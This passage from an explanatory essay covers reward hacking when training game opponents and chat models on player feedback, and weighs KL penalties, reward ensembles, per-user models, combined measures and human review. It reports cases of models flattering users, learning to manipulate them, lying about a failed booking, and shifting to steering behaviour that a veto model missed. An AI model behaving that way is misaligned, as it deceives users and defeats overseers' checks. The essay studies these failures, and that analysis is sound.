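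The comparison fits better when a game lasts for months, because the program then has time to change what the player wants. A reward based on playing time could then favour compulsive play. The comparison also fits better if the opponent talks. A language model that plays draughts and chats about the game could raise its ratings through flattery without playing any better.

Players may respond to flattery much as the child does when they discover that the adult let them win. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who notice a chatbot flattering them stop conversing with it and use it only for practical tasks. The same mechanism probably applies in games, but we can't estimate the size of the effect there from the percentages for chatbot users.

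### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to start from a program that imitates people, such as Maia, and penalise it for playing differently. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which is 0 if the two policies are the same and grows quickly if the new one often does things that the human-like one almost never does. This would rule out a program that gives away all twelve pieces, since hardly anyone plays like that. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true goal suffered once a model had moved too far from its starting point, so a limit can help.

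With heavy-tailed errors, however, the penalty may not work. Suppose the human-like program produces a game with a measured score of 100,000 once in ten billion games, purely through a fault. A new program that plays such a game once in a thousand, and otherwise plays as before, raises its average score by 100. That is an enormous reward, but 999 of every 1,000 games are no more fun than before. The divergence is only about 0.015, roughly a third of what it would be if the program made gifts in 20% of games instead of 10%.

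The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested were not so easy to exploit. For one model, they looked for the highest-scoring text they could find. Using that text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13, so the penalty would have far outweighed the gain.

A limit also can't stop a program from doing something too often if people sometimes do it too. People sometimes let a child win, so every gift in the earlier table could look human. Shapira and colleagues propose a more specific correction, which subtracts just enough reward from the unwanted behaviour to stop it becoming more common than it was at the start. For the gifts, that would mean subtracting 0.2, but the designer has to know that gifts are the problem.

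### Keeping the reward uncertain and asking again

A program can also allow for its measure being wrong. The designer trains several reward models on different parts of the players' answers and lowers the score of any game where the models' scores differ. If three models give an ordinary game 6, 6 and 6, it scores 6. If they give a strange game 9, 9 and 2, the average is 6.7, but subtracting the standard deviation lowers it to 3.4. The program plays the ordinary game and asks the child about the strange one when it gets the chance.

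This works only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. If all the answers came from children who had never seen an arranged comeback, all three models may overrate it. New answers would correct that mistake and help the program adjust as the child's skill and tastes change.

But asking again doesn't help if the program has learned to influence the answers. Williams and colleagues collected fresh feedback in every round of training, and the model learned to manipulate from it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways to define an agent's goal when a person's wishes can change. Each may either permit unwanted influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful.

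### A reward model for each player

Personal models address the differences between players most directly, and they could give one child an opponent with 6 pieces and the other an opponent with 12. But each child provides very few answers. Suppose children's tastes vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and a single answer has an error with a standard deviation of 2. After $n$ answers, the best estimate of a child's taste gives that child's own answers a weight of $n/(n+4)$ and the average child the rest. The child's own answers therefore don't reach half the weight until there are four of them, and the child's taste may have changed by then.

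OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promises them a choice of personalities as part of the solution to flattery. But letting people choose is different from having a program infer what will please them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when 14 language models were given a profile of the user just before a question, the rate at which they agreed when they shouldn't rose by 7 percentage points. Williams and colleagues expect that the manipulation in their experiments would get worse if each user had a separate model. A model fitted to what one child enjoys may also learn how to get that child to agree to things.

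### Several measures at once

A designer could combine ratings, return visits and a formula for something like suspense, hoping that their errors cancel out. In the original example, averaging four measures with independent errors raised the winner's true fun from 1.8 to 2.2. If the measures share half of their error variance, the winner's true fun is only about 2.0. Measures of fun probably share errors, because an easy win can raise a child's rating and bring the child back the next day even if another game would have been more fun.

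If the designer combines the measures in a weighted sum, a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on another. GPT-4o's training already combined many rewards, and adding one more upset the balance among them. A stricter rule is to reject any game that fails even one measure. Williams and colleagues tried something similar, using a second language model to veto harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking test the trained model stopped lying about the failed booking and instead steered users away from booking at all, a behaviour the second model was worse at catching.

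It may help to keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check. OpenAI ran a trial before releasing its update, but the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used to train the update. A studio that trains an opponent on ratings given straight after a match could check it by asking a different group of players a month later which opponent they would like to face again.

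### Leaving the last word to people

Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the trial had gone well, and later called this "the wrong call". It now says it will block a release over such judgements even when the metrics are good. Sony's team, by contrast, acted on the drivers' warning about its racing agents.

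When a human designer picks the best of only five finished opponents, luck inflates the winner's score less than it does in a large automated search. If the designer's judgement is as noisy as the measure in the first example, the best of five is overrated by about 0.8, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. The agent also never trains on the designer's verdict, unless the studio keeps adjusting the agent until the designer approves.

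Playtesters have their own biases. Denisova and Cairns warn that what players hear about a game beforehand affects their feedback, so a studio shouldn't tell its testers which opponent is the new one. Testers also tend to play for only an afternoon, which is too short for the fun to fade or for tastes to change. A small panel can easily miss the people most at risk. If an opponent exploits 2% of players, a panel of 20 has a 67% chance of including none of them. A studio would need 149 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one.
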